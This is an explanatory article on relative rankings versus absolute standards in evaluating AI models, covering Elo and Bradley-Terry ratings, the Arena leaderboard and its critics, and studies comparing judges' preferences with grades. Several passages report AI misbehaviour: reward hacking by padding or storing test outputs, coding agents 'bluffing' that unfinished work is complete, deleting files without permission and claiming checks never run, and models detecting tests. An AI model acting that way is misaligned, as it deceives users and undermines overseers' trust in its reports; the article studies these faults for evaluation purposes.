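# Relative comparison and absolute standards in training and evaluating AI models

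## Comparing and grading: what each kind of measurement can say

Relative comparison measures how good something is against others, while an absolute standard measures it against fixed criteria. The best student in a driving class may still fail the driving test, because the examiner checks whether the student can park, signal and stop in time, regardless of how the rest of the class drives. In a class of gifted drivers, the worst student may pass. Nobody can work out who will get a licence from the ranking alone, or the ranking from a list of who got one.

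AI developers use both *relative signals* and *absolute standards*. A relative signal is a judgment that one output or model is better than another, with no measure of how good either is. Developers use relative signals when they rank chatbots by public vote, as the website Arena does, train language models on people's choices between two answers, or let game-playing programs improve by playing copies of themselves. An absolute standard is a criterion that an output meets or fails regardless of other outputs, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

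The *comparator* is the model, answer or product that something is judged against. For the driving student, it is the class. An *anchor* is anything fixed that ties a relative signal to an absolute standard, such as a correct answer, a written criterion or a comparator that never changes. Suppose the driving school keeps a film of a learner who only just passed the test and compares every new student with it. The school is still only comparing, but "better than the film" now means roughly "good enough to pass".

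### Two kinds of test

Educational testing has names for this distinction. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) traces them to the American psychologist Robert Glaser, who in 1963 called a measure *criterion-referenced* if it depends on "an absolute standard of quality" and *norm-referenced* if it depends on "a relative standard". The norm is the performance of other people. A percentile is a familiar norm-referenced measure. A student at the 90th percentile of an aptitude test has outscored 90% of the test's norm group (New Learning Online, *Popham on the Types of Test*). The percentile does not show which problems the student can solve.

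Glaser's interest came from the workplace, where someone had to decide whether a trainee was ready to operate a machine. In 1962, he and David Klaus gave the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. Each level implies certain tasks that the machinist can do, so an employer can judge a machinist's level without comparing them with others. Ranking people and checking what they can do also call for different questions. Ranking requires questions that some people get right and others get wrong. A question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help rank them, though it may be good evidence that the teaching worked.

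One set of test answers can be both graded against a standard and compared with other test-takers' answers. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* describes a state that could report 35% of its students as proficient by its own standards and 60% as above the national average. At least a quarter of the students would then be above the national average but not proficient.

A fixed scale need not have a pass mark. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, shows how the two ideas came to be confused. Glaser used "criterion" to mean a scale of behaviour from no proficiency to perfect performance, but within about ten years most writers on testing used the word to mean a cut-off score. Some cut-off scores were themselves relative. California's High School Proficiency Examination set its passing score at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors, so a weaker year of seniors would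 have lowered the passing score.

### What a rating contains

The simplest summary of many comparisons is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model or answer wins. It depends heavily on the opposition, since anyone can win 90% of games against beginners. Analysts therefore usually fit a score to each competitor with the Bradley-Terry model. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

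Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.6 raises the leader's chance to 65%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. In practice, the analyst uses the formula to find the scores that make an observed record of wins and losses most probable. A win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one.

The Elo ratings of chess are a close relative, with the same curve in other units:

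P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. One Bradley-Terry unit equals about 174 Elo points. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more of them if the result was a surprise. If a game can transfer at most 32 points, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains about 24, and the opponent loses the same number. If every member of a closed club improved by the same amount, their results would follow the same pattern as before, and so would their ratings.

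Adding any constant c to every score leaves the difference between two scores unchanged, because (b + c) − (a + c) = b − a. Every predicted win rate also stays the same, so c can't be determined from wins and losses, and an analyst has to choose it. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, follows that convention and then reports its ratings around 1000, which it describes as only a reference point.

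Suppose now that two models do have abilities on some fixed scale, and that both get worse over a year.

| | Ability of A | Ability of B | A beats B | Scores made to sum to zero | A beats an unchanged model of ability 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.0 | 2.4 | 65% | +0.3 and −0.3 | 88% |
| December | 1.0 | 0.4 | 65% | +0.3 and −0.3 | 50% |

The win rate between A and B and their published scores stay the same, although January's A would beat December's A 88% of the time. Only the last column, where the comparator stays fixed, shows the decline. In the same way, a whole field can get much better while its ratings stay unchanged.

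Some evaluators use a fixed comparator for this reason. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, scores each candidate in a separate fit against the same frozen set of 20 models, so adding a candidate doesn't change the others' scores. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports both an absolute score out of 100 and a relative score, which is the model's absolute score as a percentage of the current best model's 93.67. Its designers allow for switching to a new reference when a stronger model appears. If a new model scored 98 and became the reference, the relative score of a model with 80 absolute points would drop from 85.4 to 81.6, even though its answers were the same.

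Chess best shows how much this matters, because its ratings go back decades and computers can now grade the moves themselves. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, point out that Elo numbers have no absolute meaning, though chess federations work hard to keep them stable. They used a strong program, Rybka 3, to evaluate moves from three periods between 1976 and 2009, and compared players who held the same rating in different periods. The quality of play at a given rating had stayed about constant. Rybka was a limited standard, since at the search depth they used it probably played at a rating of 2650 to 2700, below the best humans. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, reports that move-by-move research also supports this finding. Nobody reached 2700 on some lists of the 1970s, and 35 players were above it in July 2026 because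 top players got stronger.

Ratings can keep their meaning for forty years, but nothing in the formula guarantees this, and they have not kept it over longer spans or in unusual pools of players. Regan's *Should these quantities be linear* (2023) discusses the nineteenth-century champions Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz. A project that extends Elo ratings backwards puts both well over 2700 based on their results against contemporaries, but analysis of their moves by modern programs puts them under 2500. Howard describes how Claude Bloodgood, while in prison, reached second place on the United States list in 1997 with 2789 points by organising events among a small pool of low-rated inmates. A writer who examined the games put Bloodgood's real strength at 2300 at most. Officials can also change ratings directly. In March 2024 the international federation gave every player rated between 1000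 and 2000 a one-time increase, whether or not their play had improved, according to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024).

### Results that go round in a circle

Giving each competitor a single score also assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Intransitivity* is a circle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. No three scores can represent such a circle, because they would have to satisfy a > b, b > c and c > a, which would make a greater than itself.

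A fitting program will still produce scores. Suppose each of three competitors wins 70% of the time against one opponent and 30% against the other. All three have the same overall record, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pairing. All of those predictions are wrong, and a reader who saw only the scores would think the three were evenly matched.

In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) place real games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic. People generally regard chess and Go as mostly transitive, while the strategy game StarCraft II has cyclic parts. Bertrand and colleagues get better predictions by giving each player two numbers instead of one. They also show that Elo can misrank players even when there is no circle. In an example like theirs, player 1 beats both others 55% of the time, and player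 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the favourite against both opponents, but player 2 gets the higher rating because it beats player 3 so often that it wins more games overall.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds a milder misfit even among players who can choose only rock or scissors. Rock is the better move and the players don't beat one another in a cycle, but their exact win rates still don't fit on one scale.

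### Why people compare anyway

The first reason to use comparisons, despite all they leave out, is that graders use the same scale differently. One teacher marking essays out of ten may keep between 4 and 6, while a colleague never goes below 7. An essay's mark then depends on who read it, though the two teachers might well agree on which of two essays is better. AI judges have a similar weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found one that used only about 20 different scores, so that 67% of answer pairs tied. Asking it directly which answer was better recovered differences that the ties had hidden. It is less clear how much comparing improves the ranking itself. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the advantage of comparing lay in where the scores fell on the scale, and it disappeared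 after recalibration.

Comparison also cancels out the difficulty of the question. Glass cites a reading test on which 88% of second-graders picked out the word "girl" when a teacher read it aloud, and 56% picked out "firm". Both items tested the same narrow skill, but a pass mark of 80% would make the children look competent on one word and deficient on the other. If two pupils of ability a and b face the same item of difficulty d, the difficulty drops out of the difference between them: (a − d) − (b − d) = a − b. A University of Birmingham guide points out that if the top 10% get an A whatever their marks, it matters less that this year's paper was too hard. The same subtraction hid the decline of the two models in the table above, because it removes anything that affects both sides equally.

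A ranking has no ceiling. A test marked out of 100 can hardly separate several models that score 99, but contests between the models can go on separating them however much they improve. Chess programs overtook the best humans decades ago, and organisers can still rank them by playing them against each other. Freezing the comparison set gives up some of this advantage, because the set can't separate models that beat everything in it, and no finite Bradley-Terry score fits a perfect record.

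Comparisons are also often easier to collect, as *Pair2Score* (2026) notes in a study of essay marking, but many users of the results need an absolute score in the end.

Glass went much further and argued that education has virtually no absolute standards. Glass considered even the pass mark for the written driving test, typically about 90%, arbitrary, because there was little reason to think the roads would be less safe if the permitted errors doubled. The best evidence in the essay is a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges used two established methods to set the passing score for a 180-question professional examination. By one method, a minimally competent candidate should get 69% right, and by the other, 46%. On rough assumptions about the spread of marks, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the stricter standard and 63% under the looser one.

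Glass concluded that people should ask only whether performance goes up or down. That evidence counts strongly against pass marks but much less against fixed scales. To find out whether performance went up, people need to use the same test, or one of known difficulty, in both years, so Glass's position already depends on an anchor. Glass also conceded that this approach reintroduces a pass mark, because somebody must decide how large a decline to tolerate.

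### How comparisons enter training

Developers use comparisons to train models as well as to rank them. The general method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces an output, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. A short program can do the scoring when there is a *ground truth*, meaning an independently known correct answer or outcome.

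No such program exists for a letter of condolence, so developers collect *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one somebody preferred. They use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, usually by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The scores then guide the training of the first model. As with chess ratings, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 4 has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers, even though it looks like a grade.

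The *judge*, who compares or grades answers, may be a paid rater, a member of the public or another language model. A judge grading a single answer often uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparing pairs is central to collecting preferences, while marking against a rubric and giving feedback to students require scoring one answer at a time.

In *self-play*, a model trains by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent is always available and about equally strong, and programs trained this way now easily beat humans at chess and Go. But a program that plays an exact copy of itself wins half the points however strong it is, so its developers need a different opponent or another measure to find out how much it has improved.

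*Reward hacking* means raising the training score by exploiting faults in the scorer without doing the task better. If raters favored long answers, a reward model fitted to their choices would probably do the same, and a language model trained on that reward could raise its score by padding. Fixed standards can also be exploited. A program can pass a known set of tests by storing the expected outputs. Bloodgood's prison tournaments similarly exploited faults in the American chess rating system.

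### Three questions for any comparison

Models can keep winning comparisons while their quality on a fixed scale rises, stalls or falls. *Drift* is a change in quality on a fixed scale that the relative score does not show. Detecting it requires a second measurement, such as Regan and Haworth's computer analysis of chess moves.

Comparing competitors cannot reveal a *shared failure*, which is a fault they all have. If a whole driving class learned from an instructor who never checks the mirror, ranking the students won't show that none of them checks it. A judge with the same habit would miss it too.

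The anchor might be a correct answer, a rubric, a frozen set of older models or the verdict of a stronger program. Any of these can be badly chosen, too easy or open to gaming, and in some cases there is no anchor.

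## Arena: ranking chatbots by public vote

Arena, the website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. It is now a company, and since September 2025 it has sold detailed analyses to the AI developers whose models it ranks, showing how those models do with its visitors. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena has tens of millions of visitors a month, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

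### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only afterward, so that their reputations can't influence the vote. Arena at first used Elo ratings, but it now fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes the result on an Elo-like scale.

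In early September 2026 the leading text model had 1507 points, and every model in the top ten had at least 1492. By the Elo formula, a 15-point lead gives the first model an expected win rate of about 52% against the tenth. The margin of error would shrink to the size of that lead only after roughly 2,000 direct votes between the two. Arena (2026) publishes confidence intervals beside its scores and marks the ties they imply, but headlines about a new number one usually leave these out.

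Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Long answers with headings, bullet points and bold type tend to win votes, and in 2024 Arena introduced *style control* to estimate this effect and remove it. Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + s × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

Here a and b are the models' scores, and s is the effect of style, which the fitting program estimates from the votes. There is a separate s for length and for each kind of formatting. The program can distinguish the effect of style from ability because a model's answers vary in length and formatting from one question to the next. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than their rivals', s for length is positive.

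Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are typically longer, and the extra length accounts for 43 of those points, A's style-controlled lead is 27 points. A would then win about 54% of votes when the two answers are equally long.

This correction covers only the features that Arena counts. It doesn't adjust for a confident tone, so a false statement keeps any votes it won by sounding confident. The correction can also remove too much. A longer answer sometimes wins because it includes something useful that the shorter one left out, and the correction may still attribute part of that win to length.

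### The best of 27 variants

The most detailed criticism of Arena came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this interest in the paper. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than competing models.

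Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under false names, collect votes and decide which model to release. In their best-known finding, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, based on battles they collected on the site between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate board for models that read images. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

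Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus some random error, because it meets a limited number of voters. Some variants are lucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the luckiest of 27 will on average score 2.0 standard errors above its true rating. A standard error is about 347/√n rating points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, so the inflation depends on both the number of variants and the number of votes:

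| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 500 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 24 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 31 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 35 | 14 |

In September 2026, 13 points would have covered most of the distance between tenth place and first.

The paper's estimates are larger and inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between the variants, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure for the effect of luck is more believable, since it is close to the 14 points in the table, which slightly overstates the error because it ignores ties.

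Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. But a developer who is allowed to withhold the lower score can move up the leaderboard through noise alone.

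Arena's other defence was that the excess disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. If the 3,000 lucky votes stay in the calculation, the average excess halves after 3,000 fresh votes and falls to a tenth of its original size after 27,000. However, developers announce their model's rank on the day of release, when the excess is greatest. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

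New votes will not remove a real difference between two versions of a model. When Cohere entered two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Both were serious candidates for release by the company's internal measures. Arena considers it good that its votes help developers find their best model. Whether this is good depends on how well the votes match what users need. A developer who chooses among 27 versions this way will get the one that Arena's voters like most, whatever its other qualities.

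The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most private variants in the paper's count. Arena agreed to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, but it kept its rule of publishing results only for models the public can use. The critics wanted every submitted score to stay public and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

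### Who gets the data

Votes and prompts are also useful for training. A developer whose model runs on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to it. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data on their models. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

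Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

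A larger difference was how often visitors saw each company's models. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the most training data to the developers who are already ahead.

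To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

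| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, equivalent to a gain of about 205 Elo points, while the score on MMLU, a fixed test of knowledge, fell slightly. Somebody who saw only the win rates would conclude that the third copy was much better than the first.

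Arena objected that the experiment did not measure performance on Arena, because a language model did the judging and the 500 prompts never changed. That is a fair objection to quoting the 112% gain as a gain on the live board, though the paper reports that ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model may learn to explain things more clearly without learning new facts. Some of the gain on ArenaHard could have been a real improvement of that sort. The experiment shows that training on Arena's data can greatly raise a model's relative score without increasing its knowledge, but not how much its answers improved.

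Although visitors write Arena's questions live, some prompts recur, so a developer who has one month's prompts already has part of the next month's test. In a sample of nearly 200,000 single-question conversations, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, and about 9% reappeared either word for word or nearly so.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, while Singh and colleagues were still gathering data, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta had obtained that score with an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. When Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard a few days later, it ranked about 32nd.

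Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this. Arena said afterwards that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters. The programmer Simon Willison called Arena's statement a "pseudo-apology" and noted that the dispute had drawn attention to the number of models that developers were testing in private.

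The experimental version had a recognisable style. Surge AI, a company that sells human-written training data, describes one answer that used bullet points, bold text and emojis to avoid a simple question. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has an interest in showing that its paid experts judge better than volunteers, and its staff aren't necessarily right in every case. But in one case the voters were clearly wrong, because they preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

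A fall of 30 places is far more than chance in the voting could explain. Arena's visitors preferred the model that Meta had entered, and the votes measured that preference correctly, but Meta released a different model. Arena needed a rule that the model on the leaderboard must be the one available to the public. A better rating formula could not have prevented the problem.

### When the voters, questions and rivals change

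The mix of prompts on Arena changes over time, whereas chess ratings have stayed meaningful for decades partly because the game has stayed the same. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, and Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Visitors also asked more questions about mathematics and programming. A model that is strong in Russian could gain points over such a period without being changed.

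Some subjects hardly come up on Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which excluded most long documents. A rating is therefore an average over the prompts visitors happened to submit, and a company that wants a model to summarise contracts might get a very different ranking if its own staff voted.

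A model's opponents also change, because Arena retires old models. By April 2025 it had officially retired 47 of the 243 public models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. In its reply, Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

A retired model's rating still depends on its old votes, which came from the old mix of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The simulation began with mostly the first kind of task and then moved towards the second. If D retired halfway through, it could not regain points on the tasks that suited it, and the final ranking differed from the one produced when D stayed. Since they chose the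 win rates, the simulation shows only that retirement can distort a ranking, and the distortion on the real leaderboard may be much smaller.

Retirement also weakens the links between old and new models. Arena can compare two models that were never paired if they share opponents or if a chain of opponents connects them. If retirement broke every chain between two groups of models, the votes could not determine the rating gap between them. Arena's published code at one time fixed the level of the scale by setting an old open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points, but comparisons between new and old models are still only as reliable as the votes connecting them.

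Scores from different years are hard to compare. The leader in September 2026 had 1507 points, 90 more than experimental Maverick had in April 2025, which would predict that the newer model wins about 63% of the time. But the two models have probably never been matched against each other, visitors now ask different questions, and Arena has since made style control the default. The newer model is surely much better, though the evidence for that comes mainly from tests with fixed answers.

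Arena collects one vote that could serve as a rough absolute standard. A visitor who clicks "both are bad" is saying that neither answer was good enough, but the rating formula treats this click as an ordinary tie. Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and A wins 150 votes, B wins 50 and the other 800 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 55% and a lead of about 35 rating points. The lead would be the same if all 800 visitors had clicked "both are bad", even though four out of five visitors would have rejected both answers.

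The datasets that Arena has released label "both are bad" votes separately from other ties, so anyone can count them. A falling share of these votes would suggest that models were meeting more of their users' needs, but the measure would be imperfect because people ask harder questions and expect more as models improve.

### Arena starts to grade

In 2026 Arena began to add measures that don't depend on which of two answers a visitor prefers. In July it launched a ranking that includes factual accuracy, for which it had labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations. Arena combines these labels with the votes in a single Bradley-Terry fit, in which accuracy has a default weight of 25%. It expects that a model will be essentially unable to reach the top if it makes many false claims, or if it makes none but isn't helpful. A hospital would presumably choose a higher weight for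 accuracy.

The larger change came in June with a leaderboard for *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using tools, for instance to run commands or edit files. Comparing two agents could mean following an hour of work from each, which is too much to ask of a visitor who wants a broken program repaired. Arena instead assigns one model to each session at random and records what happens. Because the assignment is random, no model systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users.

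Arena started with five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent managed to carry out corrections that the user asked for;
- how many further commands the agent needed to recover after one of its commands failed;
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

Each of these is a result for one agent in one session. An agent that calls a nonexistent tool has failed on that signal regardless of what other agents do. But Arena then turned the results back into a comparison. An agent's published score was its "net improvement":

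net improvement of model k = average result with model k − average result over a baseline mix of models

The baseline typically gives every model on the board equal weight. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of tasks and the board average is 60%. Its net improvement is 10 points. If strong new models then raise the average to 68%, its net improvement falls to 2 points, even though its success rate hasn't changed. Arena (2026) ranked 49 models on its 13 August board, with Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%. Readers can tell from these numbers which agent did better, but not how often either one succeeded. Arena has the underlying success rates, which it doesn't have for paired votes, and could publish them.

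In November Arena replaced the percentages with index scores. Its *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November covers 69 models and just over a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On the task-completion signal, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first with 1,346 and Fable 5.2 second with 1,338, so Fable's large overall lead comes from other signals, such as praise and response to corrections. Fable's median cost per task was $33.11, against $8.38 for Sonnet. Somebody who mainly wants finished code could reasonably choose Sonnet, but they couldn't tell that from the overall score alone.

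Most of these signals also depend on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a user believes the agent and clicks the approval button, the session counts as a success.

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October, measures this kind of behaviour directly. According to IT之家, it covers three faults: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. It found that newer generations behaved better than older ones, but even leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they had never performed.

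The index judges all three faults by absolute standards, so a count of them can reveal a failure that the whole field shares. Arena looks for them in real sessions because, it says, fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. The counts will still miss any lie that no person or model recognises in the record of a session.

The first results also ranked the models differently from the coding board. Several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, although a Fable model led the coding index the following month.

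## Studies that asked for comparisons and grades of the same answers

Arena's visitors can ask anything, so most of the questions behind their votes have no answer key. Other researchers have collected both comparisons and grades of the same answers, or comparisons of answers to questions with known solutions. Their results show what each kind of judgment gets right.

### Ranking models without an answer key

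*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) provides the best evidence for comparison. Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed any multiple-choice options, so models had to write out their answers. They then used a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge. They showed it two models' answers to the same question, without the right answer, and asked which was more likely to be correct. Finally, they used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the judge's choices into a ranking of 10 to 27 models for each benchmark.

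On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation between this ranking and the models' true accuracy was above 0.9. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between 6% and 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

SimpleQA was harder for the judge, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions. The judge's comparisons still put only 11 of the 55 model pairs (20%) in the wrong order. When Remeli and Hardt asked the same judge to mark each answer alone as correct or incorrect, its grades put 21 pairs (38%) in the wrong order. Apparently, a judge that doesn't know an answer can still tell, more often than not, which of two attempts is better.

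This advantage depends on the judge. OpenAI's o3, which could answer 59% of the SimpleQA questions, produced a better ranking by grading than by comparing. Comparing worked better for three of the four weak judges, but one of them, Microsoft's phi-4, still put 42% of pairs in the wrong order this way. Guessing would put 50% in the wrong order.

The remaining weak judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, ranked models better by grading answers than by comparing them, although its grades were far too lenient. It marked 91% of attempted answers correct. The three weakest models were right only 4% to 11% of the time, yet Gemma marked just 8% to 22% of their answers wrong. It marked 1% to 2% wrong for the three strongest, which were right about half the time. The grades were useless as estimates of accuracy but put the models in roughly the right order, so grading answers one at a time can still provide only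 relative information.

In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only these comparisons, they still put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. One reason was *echo*, their term for a model repeating itself after its final answer. When they tested this by adding repeated text to the first of two answers, its win rate fell from 65% to 29%. The effect largely disappeared when only one answer was correct.

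Models that echoed more also tended to be less accurate, so the judge's bias against echoing helped it rank the models by accuracy. A developer could presumably train a model to stop echoing without making it more accurate, and the judge would then overrate it. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons. They also note that a ranking cannot detect "collective incompetence". The most accurate model in their SimpleQA ranking was right on only 54% of the questions it attempted.

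### What clinicians preferred and what they rated as harmful

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found a much looser connection in medicine between winning a comparison and being good enough. They used data from MOOVE, a platform where more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries judged models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians made 26,804 comparisons without knowing which models they were judging. They also gave over 376,000 ratings from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers counted a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure because, under the rubric, those scores are only for answers that could mislead or endanger someone.

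Here are six of the 12 models in their main table:

| Place by clinicians' preference | Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as the runner-up. But the models did not all face the same cases. Different specialties selected different models, and only some models had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms, where 90% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. GPT-4o had to interpret images, but the first four models in the table did not. We therefore can't tell from the failure rates which model is safest.

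The paper also reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. If first place counts as 1, this would mean that more popular models failed more often. The main table does not support that, since the correlation calculated from its 12 rows is about 0.06, which is practically no relation. Leaving out GPT-OSS alone would raise it to 0.38, with less popular models failing more often, so 12 models are too few to establish much.

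The individual votes are better evidence, since in each one the same clinician rated two answers to the same case. Elhassan and colleagues had full data for 5,168 votes. Depending on the criterion, the chosen answer was rated worse than the rejected one in only 2% to 4% of votes, but it was rated no better in 39% to 46%.

Clinicians' choices rarely contradicted their ratings. On harmlessness, the chosen answer had the higher rating in 54% of votes, the same rating in 42% and the lower one in 4%. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmful 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is 97%. Some clinicians may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice, which would inflate both figures. The larger problem is the 42% of votes with equal harmlessness ratings, because the vote doesn't show whether both answers were safe or both were dangerous.

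Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from features of the answers. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The researchers call the first three "surface" features, which seems too harsh, since an incomplete answer to a medical question can hurt a patient. The two sets of features also overlap heavily, so the result doesn't show that clinicians cared more about presentation than safety.

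As a remedy, the researchers reversed every vote in which the rejected answer had the higher rating for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the ranking. Several models changed places. The new ranking takes more account of safety, but it still shows only how the models compare with one another.

### How the order can be right when the level is unknown

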